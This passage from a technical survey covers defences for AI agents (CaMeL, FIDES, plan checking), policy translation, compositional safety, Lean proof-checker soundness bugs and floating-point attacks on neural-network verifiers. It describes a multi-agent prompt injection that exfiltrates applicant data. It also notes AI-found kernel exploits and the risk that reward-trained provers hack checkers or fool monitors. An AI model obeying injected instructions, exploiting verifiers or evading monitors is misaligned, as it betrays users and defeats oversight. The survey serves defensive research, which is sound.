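Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from the last row that strong models no longer need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and attackers who did adapt succeeded against every leading model tested in a large trial. A fixed plan should hold up better against new attacks because it doesn't depend on the model recognising them.

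The researchers tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output. The researchers had to add a full description of what every tool returns before CaMeL could do reasonably well. Other tasks can't be planned in advance at all, such as a request to do whatever is on today's to-do list, because no model can write the program without reading the list.

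### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives the planning model more freedom because it keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

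The conversation also has a label, and once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted results with named variables. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The main model can also open the variable, but then the conversation loses its trusted label.

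Before each tool call, FIDES can check two basic rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it was trusted. Data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it. Engineers can adjust these rules, for example to allow untrusted text in the body of a message while still requiring its recipient to be trusted.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The planning model has to learn from the emails whether to create the event. FIDES has the quarantined model answer "yes" or "no", and the planning model reads only that answer. An attacker can influence this one bit, but it is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy may reasonably allow the agent to continue. The quarantined model then extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar,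 so the attacker can still cause a false appointment.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES with its policy checks on, three attacks succeeded by AgentDojo's own scoring, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection, leaving none. Their reasons for excluding attacks included that the policy allowed the action, or that the attack changed only some text. The zero count therefore means that no attack broke the policy, which is all that FIDES guarantees. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and obeying what it found there.

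The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and a field wrongly labeled "trusted" would let an attack through even if FIDES worked correctly.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

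| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent cut its average success rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Many of the remaining failures were tasks blocked by design. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. FIDES did better with o1, an early reasoning model, completing 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks.

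The theorem about FIDES covers only *explicit* flows of secret data, in which the data itself ends up somewhere public. Suppose a user asks the agent to post "see you at 3" in a public channel if a confidential email mentions layoffs, and nothing otherwise. The post contains no secret text, but anyone who knows about the request can tell from it that the email mentions layoffs. As the previous section explained, a monitor that watches a single run can't enforce secrecy in this stronger sense. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule, but it would in effect ban public actions after the agent had read anything secret. Their model also leaves out timing, as seL4's does.

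Labels are also hard to use in practice because nobody can yet determine which parts of a language model's input influenced its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that after enough steps every piece of data may then have every label, which would make the labels useless.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL and FIDES check each tool call just before making it. An agent may therefore spend an hour analysing a security alert before the check blocks its last step. CaMeL could check earlier, because it writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs.

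Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a *finite-state machine*, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them. They label each point with the tools called so far and the origin of each argument. A program called a *model checker* then checks every path through the diagram against rules about whole runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns the path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. Because the number of times a loop will repeat is unknown, the checker allows for any number. It may therefore reject a safe plan, but if the translation is correct, it shouldn't approve one that can break the rules.

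Checking a plan before it runs can cover some rules that Schneider's run-time monitors can't enforce. For example, a model checker can verify that every path through the plan closes any incident ticket it opens. But this check covers only the plan, and the tool that closes tickets may still fail when the agent calls it. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, can't be checked until the plan runs.

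### From a written policy to a formal one

All these systems assume someone has supplied the right policy. On a phone, a developer can list an app's permissions once, because the app does a fixed set of things. A general-purpose agent may book a flight and then edit a contract, and each task needs different permissions. People also write most of the relevant rules in ordinary language, with words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" that no program can interpret without further definitions.

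One remedy is to have a language model translate the rules into logic and let a solver reason about the result. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks and Google's VeriGuard both do this. The solver's conclusions are guaranteed to follow from the formal rules, but developers can only measure how often those rules match the original text, not prove that they do.

One of the examples in *CaMeLoT* shows how easily the two come apart. The written policy says that an incident ticket must exist at every step, and that the agent must resolve it or escalate it to the response team before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the translation with this formula:

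Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

A plan that never opens a ticket satisfies the formula, which applies only once a ticket is open, but the written policy forbids that plan. Unless "closed" includes escalation, the formula also rejects a plan that escalates the ticket, which the policy allows. The formula is a simplified illustration, not a rule from a working system, but a model checker would have enforced it as written.

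Small changes in a formula can matter just as much. Another of their policies requires the response team's approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network, which the formula "always, if the computer is isolated, the team has approved" expresses. If a translator instead wrote "always, if the computer is isolated, the team eventually approves", the agent could isolate the computer first and get approval later. Both formulas look plausible to a hurried reader, and a proof of either would be valid.

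*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for a correct translation: the text and the formal policy must agree, in every situation the system can reach, about what is allowed. No program can check this exactly, because the text is ambiguous. According to the paper, existing systems typically rely on a language model's translation without validating it. It identifies three things that researchers would need:

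- definitions for the terms that the text leaves open, such as which websites count as trusted
- restricted ways of writing rules that make agreement easier to check
- a bound on how far a translation may differ from the original.

CaMeLoT has a partial version of the second. Its translator must choose from a fixed list of requirement types, and an ordinary program rejects any requirement that names a nonexistent tool. This catches malformed requirements, but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning.

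Even a translator with high accuracy on individual rules can easily make a mistake somewhere in a policy. If it gets each rule right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all the rules in a 50-rule policy right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. An attacker needs only one wrong rule. If a company translates its policy once, employees can read the fifty formulas and correct them, but nobody can do that for rules that a system extracts afresh from each user's request.

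Another option is to replace the formal policy with a second language model that checks whether each action is acceptable. This model may identify what is "sensitive" more accurately than any formula, but it becomes part of the trusted computing base, so the guarantee again depends on how a model responds to hostile text.

### Does safety compose?

Many agents now work in teams or gain new tools over time. Two works from 2026 argue that checking the parts separately can't establish that the whole is safe.

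Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system by its *capabilities* and by rules for how some capabilities produce others. Let u₁ be the ability to read patient records, u₂ the ability to post on a public website, and f the publication of patient records, which the hospital forbids. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. To find out what a set of capabilities can lead to, one adds everything whose prerequisites are all present and repeats until nothing changes:

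- {u₁} leads only to {u₁}, so an agent with only u₁ is safe.
- {u₂} leads only to {u₂}, so an agent with only u₂ is safe.
- {u₁, u₂} leads to {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents together are unsafe.

This shows that a team of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that similar effects are familiar from logic and computer security. The paper's application to AI agents is still useful, because a company might naturally approve agents one by one.

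The counterexample doesn't refute assume-guarantee reasoning. The check on the first agent covered only what that agent could do, so it relied on an unstated assumption that nobody else in the system could post publicly. Written as a contract, the result of the check would be "If no other agent can post publicly, this agent will not cause records to be published." The second agent violates that assumption, so the contracts together don't establish that the records will stay unpublished. Spera distinguishes the result from assume-guarantee work because neither agent breaks its guarantee. That is true, but a contract can also fail because its assumption is false, as happened when Chapar's proof relied on a reliable network.

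Spera also proves that a team is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. Here the only such set is {u₁, u₂}. Teams can therefore be checked against a list of these sets. Making the list can be very slow for a large system, but it only has to be done once for a given set of rules. Testing a single team without the list is fast. Removing a capability never makes a safe team unsafe, so only additions require a new check.

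Spera's claim that better component design can't fix the problem is too strong. In Spera's model, agents that join a team automatically pool all their capabilities, but engineers can put a barrier between real agents. If the software never lets text from patient records reach the agent that posts, the two capabilities never combine, and the rule that produces f no longer describes the system. Information-flow labels provide this kind of barrier.

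Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Booking a flight only after checking both its price and the visa rules would count as such a step, so the figure gives little indication of danger. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for danger directly, in agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools from experience. In the paper's introductory example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people and another adds a bank account to the list that this group may use. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

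Two updates that are each safe and useful alone can be unsafe together. This was true of 22 of the 157 such pairs tested on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on a second and 19 of 1,243 on a third. There were also 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every single update and every pair in the set was safe, so checking all pairs would have missed them. Nobody had designed the updates as attacks, which shows that the problem arises in ordinary use. The rates differ too much between benchmarks to predict how often.

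### Agents that send each other messages

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that communicate. Their agent αₖ sends the number k and stops. Agent βₖ runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because αₖ never runs anything and βₖ never receives a number. A team of αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j.

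They conclude that no list of approved agents can guarantee that a pair is safe if and only if both members are on the list. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, all four agents would have to be on it. But α₁ and β₁ are unsafe together.

The proof rules out a list that approves every safe pair and no others, but it allows a stricter list that rejects some harmless agents. For example, one could approve only agents that never request a dangerous program, whatever messages they receive. No team of approved agents would ever make a dangerous request, because each member's guarantee covers every message it could get. However, no β would qualify, so the list would exclude the safe pair α₁ and β₂.

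Even this stricter test can miss a dangerous program that is split between agents. Franco and Gershenson show that any program can be split into two programs, neither of which does what the original did. One agent can run the first and send the output to another agent, which runs the second. A monitor that sees only one of the agents won't see the dangerous program, even if it could recognise that program perfectly. Monitoring both agents together provides at least the information needed to detect it, but agents that belong to different companies may not share a monitor.

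The impossibility results in Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox* are narrower than its title implies. They apply to agents with no limit on time or memory, and to methods that must work for every agent. If memory and running time are limited and a program can recognise a dangerous request, one can decide whether a team of agents is safe by simulating it until its state repeats. This is rarely practical because the number of possible states grows so quickly with each added agent. In their model, an agent that remembers four numbers from 0 to 7 has at most (7 + 3)⁴ = 10,000 possible states. Two such agents have up to 100 million, and three have up to a trillion. Franco and Gershenson say that safe agents may still be possible to build. Engineers can also use a monitor that blocks forbidden actions as they come up, which avoids the need to predict behaviour.

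CaMeL is a practical test of whether explicit contracts solve the problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator requested information about job applicants from a database agent, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The planning models of the orchestrator and the database agent never received it. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treats requests from the orchestrator as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore treated the instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

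As CaMeL guarantees, every agent followed a plan based only on the request it received. This guarantee is useful only if the request is trustworthy, and nothing in the orchestrator ensured that. All the successful attacks on teams with CaMeL in the AgentDojo tests exploited this gap.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, turns the missing assumption into a rule that the interpreter enforces. A request from one agent to another now consists of an instruction, which must not depend on the output of any tool, and a set of variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can use but not read. In the example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" to the colleague and attach the summary as a variable.

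The proof that this works for the whole team starts with the top agent. The user's request fixes that agent's plan, which fixes the instructions to the agents below it, which fix their plans, and so on down. Untrusted data can still choose between branches, but every branch comes from trusted input. In the tests, successful attacks fell to zero for all five models. The share of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The proof covers teams in which each agent takes instructions from only one other.

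## What if the tool that issues or checks the certificate is wrong?

Certificates come from programs that report "proved", and these programs have bugs. Engineers can limit the damage by separating proof finding from proof checking, so that users have to trust only the checker.

### Finding a proof and checking it

Suppose a verifier reports that no number x satisfies both x ≥ 3 and 2x ≤ 5. A user who doesn't trust the verifier can ask for a proof, which here consists of two multipliers, 2 and 1. Multiplying the first condition by 2 gives 2x ≥ 6, and multiplying the second by 1 leaves 2x ≤ 5. Together they imply 6 ≤ 5, which is false. With thousands of conditions, finding the multipliers takes a complicated program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If the check succeeds, the result holds even if the program that found the multipliers has bugs.

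*Proof assistants* such as Lean extend this idea to almost all of mathematics. A Lean proof is a piece of data that records every logical step, and a program called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed set of rules. If the kernel is correct, any statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms. This holds no matter who produced the proof, even if it was a careless student or a language model trying to cheat.

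Lean's kernel resembles the Air Force panel's reference monitor. Every proof has to pass through it, nobody may tamper with it, and it should be small enough to examine. The elaborator, a much larger component, translates what people type into the kernel's format. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the elaborator is untrusted by design, so the kernel must reject bad proofs without its help.

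### Proofs that nobody has to read

AI systems made heavy use of this design in autumn 2026. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has 500,000 lines. In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Four days later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people rushed to check it with a kernel that Breitner had just created.

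Lean's kernel checks every step of the Fermat proof, so nobody has to read it all, which would take 150 days without sleep at one line per second. Ordinary papers lack this protection. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that the three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code.

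### What a reader must still inspect

A kernel can't check whether S is the statement people care about. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

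A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately misleading version, which replaces "the sum equals the target" with "the sum minus the target is 0". In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. For a target of 20, the primes 3 and 3 therefore pass as a solution, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. The same pair passes for every even target from 6 upwards, but in a test of 999,998 targets it was a genuine solution for only one. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

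Checking a statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, about 5,600 lines of code contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them. This is reasonable evidence for a precise list of groups, because a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false. A proof of the Goldbach statement would not be evidence that the statement was right, because the mistake made it easier to prove.

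The Lean code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never said that it covered more.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't follow the argument in the written paper, and that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This objection matters to someone who wants to know whether the written argument is correct, but it doesn't undermine the theorem, because the kernel checked a complete proof of the formal statement, wherever that proof came from. No program can translate every text faithfully, but people can still read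 a particular statement and agree on what it means.

Finally, the reader has to check which axioms the theorem depends on. Lean can list them, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, names three standard ones that are harmless. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list matters. Its proof is a few lines long, and Lean's editor put the usual check marks beside it. But the proof used a feature that runs compiled code and accepts the answer without a kernel check. For one operation on text, the compiled code disagreed with the mathematical definition, which gave a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The list of axioms contained an extra entry for the compiled code, so a reader who checked the list would have seen that the proof relied on it.

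For a certified AI component, the statement being proved is the specification. A proof checker's kernel would have accepted a valid proof about the wrong decompression formula in Cryspen's cryptographic library, because it checks only whether the proof is valid, not whether the formula is correct.

### Capable AI against small checkers

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, May 2026) describes a system in which AI provers write proofs about cryptographic code. The paper states that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks each proof. That holds only if the kernel has no errors that an AI could exploit.

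In March 2026, Stérin had already used a Claude model to search the checkers of Lean and another proof assistant, Rocq (formerly Coq), for *soundness* errors, which let a checker accept a false statement. The model found seven proofs of a falsehood that Rocq's checker accepted and none that Lean's did. Each was serious, because someone who can prove one falsehood can prove anything, including that a faulty program is safe.

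After the clean result for Lean, Patrick Hulin found a soundness error in it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed the error on July 22. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

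The disproof exploited a missing check in how Lean's kernel handles one complicated kind of definition. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. De Moura explains that nanoda did make the missing check, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated error. The disproof was constructed so that the part the kernel never examined was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. nanoda's developers had already fixed the error. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

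Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it, and Lean's developers produced a fix in one hour. Lean proofs are stored as data, so users can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to do this, since someone could have forged a proof of any safety property that a certification required.

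These cases show that AI can exploit a kernel, but Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit errors in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Still, *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. That seems sensible, because developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and an exploit would earn the same reward as a real proof.

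### Separate processes and verified kernels

A Lean file can run its own code while Lean compiles it. If the kernel is running in the same process, that code may be able to alter the kernel's memory, which violates the panel's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. A tool called comparator prevents this by building the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exporting it as plain data and checking it outside the sandbox. It also compares the proved statement with one that the user wrote separately, so the producer can't substitute an easier one.

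Comparator stops many attacks, but not those that work through the exported data. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five confirmed soundness errors that the developers fixed in July and August. Three, including Hulin's, did not affect comparator. The other two did, and one of these was behind the Collatz disproof.

OpenAI then used its own models to help search for more ways to prove a falsehood in Lean, and found three, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). One relied on a bug in the Lean runtime, like the memory error that affected lean-zip, and required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. All three needed specially constructed input, so they were unlikely to affect mathematicians checking their own work.

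The developers' most ambitious response was to verify a kernel. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would come with four additional kernels, among them con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A falsehood has no model, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of one. Even with verification, con-leche needs 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Lean's main mathematical library.

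The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the argument slightly circular. If the kernel had an error and the proof relied on it, con-leche could be wrong too. This seems unlikely for a proof that was not written to exploit the kernel. A greater risk comes from the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program, because the guarantee covers only its algorithm. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's runtime and Rust's are unlikely to share an error, so if one version accepts a forged proof, the other should reject it.

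### Exact proofs about inexact arithmetic

Most neural network verifiers don't produce a proof that a separate program can check, so users have to trust the whole verifier. Verifiers also usually analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but actual networks use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2²⁴) gives 16,777,216.

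Consider a guard that takes a number x, computes two layers and flags the input if y is above 0.5:

- h = ReLU(x + 16,777,216)
- y = h − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every x from 0 to 1, so a verifier can prove that the guard flags every input from 0.8 to 1. In single precision, the first layer rounds x + 16,777,216 to 16,777,216 for all these inputs, so y is 0 and the guard passes them all.

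Ordinary trained networks don't contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but even a tiny error can invalidate a certificate that holds with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this on trained image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted the brightness of a picture until a complete verifier could only just certify it, then searched the certified region around it and found pictures that the running network misclassified. They also designed networks for which an incomplete verifier reached false conclusions.

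Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact answer lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this isn't enough, because the running network may not compute the exact answer. In the example, a verifier that keeps 53 binary digits would correctly report that the exact y lies between about 0.8 and 1, while the guard outputs 0.

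The order in which numbers are added can also change the result. Adding 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216 in single precision gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, often whichever is fastest. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A dishonest supplier could therefore submit a network that passes verification but misbehaves on the customer's hardware.

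One remedy is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. When a computer adds n products in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ × T, where T is the sum of the products' absolute values. For 1,000 products with T = 100, the bound is about 0.006, so rounding in a linear head can't change the decision if the head's sum z stays at least 0.1 from its threshold throughout the certified region. In the example guard, T is over 33 million and the possible error is several units, so a verifier using this bound would not certify the guard.

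The bound is harder to use for a whole network, because errors from one layer pass into the next and the worst cases add up. Many language models also store numbers in a format with only 8 significant binary digits, in which 256 + 1 is 256. Engineers can avoid rounding by building networks that compute with small whole numbers, which computers add exactly in any order. Jia and Rinard verified networks of this kind in which weights and activations take only two values, a restriction that makes verification easier but limits what engineers can build.

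Researchers have also built small checkers for these tools. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to supply proofs. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the verifier can split the problem into cases in which every condition is linear. For each case without a counterexample, it supplies multipliers like the 2 and 1 in the first example. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later wrote a checker for these proofs that uses exact arithmetic, and proved the checker correct. It catches the verifier's rounding mistakes, but it would still approve the example guard, because the proof is valid for exact arithmetic and only the running network departs from exact arithmetic.

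### Two checkers and one attacker

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that a second checker is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written five days after the Collatz disproof appeared, he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He would rather make kernels simpler by deriving complicated kinds of definition from a few basic principles instead of building them in. The Collatz error was in such a built-in feature, which supports his argument for simplicity.

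The case against second checkers has since weakened. Two days later, De Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further errors an OpenAI model had found in the kernel that week. Of the three found by September, nanoda caught the exploits of one and was not exposed to another, which was in Lean's runtime, but it accepted the false proof based on the third.

The protection a second checker adds depends on whether faulty proofs come from honest mistakes or from an attacker. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000. If the faults are honest mistakes and the checkers' errors are unrelated, both will accept only about one faulty proof in a million, a thousandfold improvement over one checker. An attacker, however, searches for errors to exploit. If finding one takes ten days per checker, finding one in each takes 20 days, after which the attacker may be able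 to combine them in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did. In that case, the second checker only doubles the attacker's work.

Different checkers may also have related errors. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same error as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that soundness errors tend to occur where a developer never considered that something could go wrong. Two developers working from the same description can easily overlook the same case. Using several checkers also doesn't catch problems that are outside the task they all perform. Six kernels accepted the misleading Goldbach statement, and two network verifiers that both assume exact arithmetic would accept the guard that flags nothing.

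In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on how well these defences will work. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Both expect AI to find more errors. Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, bets that people will spot the flaw sooner because exploits are brittle. For example, the elaborator rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof when it is written as ordinary Lean source code. Max points out that a model trained to get past both the kernel and the AI systems that monitor it could probably fool many people too.

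Thomas's example shows that even an untrusted component can expose a forgery if the attacker didn't prepare for it. Users gain most from checkers with different designs, compilers and runtimes, especially if the producer of the proof doesn't know which ones they will run. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that developers use to test them against one another. Running many checkers is practical for most proofs, but de Moura says the current method doesn't scale to the largest, which now exceed 50 million lines.

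## How can a safety case argue from a certified part to the whole system?

A proof about one part of a system almost never covers everything that a regulator or customer wants to know, so engineers use it as one piece of a larger argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four ingredients:

- *Claims* are statements that can be true or false, such as "the reactor will shut down when it overheats".
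- *Evidence* includes proofs, test results, maintenance records and expert judgements.
- *Arguments* give the reasons why the evidence and the smaller claims support the larger ones.
- *Defeaters* are reasons why an argument might fail. Some suggest that a claim is false, as a failed test does. Others break the link between evidence and claim, as when engineers find that they tested the wrong version.

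*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence among several. The value of this evidence depends on whether the proof is sound, whether the tools are trustworthy and whether the verified model matches the system in use.

A gap in this kind of argument is easy to miss. For example, "The head is certified, so the classifier works" sounds reasonable but leaves out the backbone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore recommend that every step be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. A writer who follows this rule has to add the missing claims and find evidence for each.

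### A safety case for a chatbot

Suppose the company from the first section wants to claim that, over the next year, its chatbot will not give anyone usable help with making poisons. It has a certificate for the head of its classifier, covering a region B of activation space. Together, the following claims would be enough to establish this.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater | Does the proof support it? |
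|---|---|---|---|
| The head flags every activation in B | The certificate | The verifier has a bug | Yes |
| The head in use behaves like the one the verifier analysed | File fingerprints, a bound on rounding errors | Someone retrained the head afterwards | No |
| The backbone maps every poison request into B | Sample requests | A request in cipher lands elsewhere | No |
| The company's definition of "poison request" includes every request whose answer would help a poisoner | Expert review | The experts forgot a substance, or a user splits the request into innocent questions | No |
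| No answer reaches the user after a flag | Tests or proofs about the surrounding software | The voice interface skips the classifier | No |
| All of this stays true for a year | Rules for approving changes | A fine-tuning run moves the activations | No |

The proof supports one of the six claims. The claim about the backbone is probably false as written, since every guard that Kezins and colleagues tested gave at least one toxic text a very low score. An honest company would replace "every poison request" with a percentage estimated from samples, which would make the main claim a percentage too.

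Once the company does this, the certificate adds almost nothing. Testers who run sample requests through the backbone to check whether they land in B could just as easily run them through the whole classifier and count the misses. The classifier flags every request that lands in B and some that land outside it, so the direct test can only give an equal or better result.

A stronger proof about the head wouldn't help much either. Suppose an assessor has a 1% doubt about the head, a 20% doubt about the backbone and a 5% doubt about each of the other four claims. The chance that at least one claim is false is then at most 1 + 20 + (4 × 5) = 41%. A flawless proof about the head would lower that limit only to 40%.

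### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

Safety cases often rely on a second line of defence. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. It therefore had to meet a target of no more than one failure per 1,000 *demands* (events that call for a shutdown). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

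Engineers can multiply two systems' failure rates to find how often both fail together only if the failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers can't assume this. Failures can coincide because some demands are hard for every system. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and both fail together on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001). That is a hundred times the one in a million that engineers would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

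*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains how to multiply failure rates when failures are independent, and suggests a group of models that look for malicious inputs as a possible use. Those models are unlikely to fail independently, because models trained on similar data tend to have similar blind spots and an attacker will look for an input that fools them all.

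Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that engineers can justify. Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand. Instead of B's failure rate, use pB, the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The derivation has three steps:

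1. The reactor is safe if A works on this demand, and it is also safe if B is perfect. The whole system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still work on some of the demands where A fails. Assume the worst, which is that it never does. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If we already know pA, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A will fail this time. The two events are therefore independent, and P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

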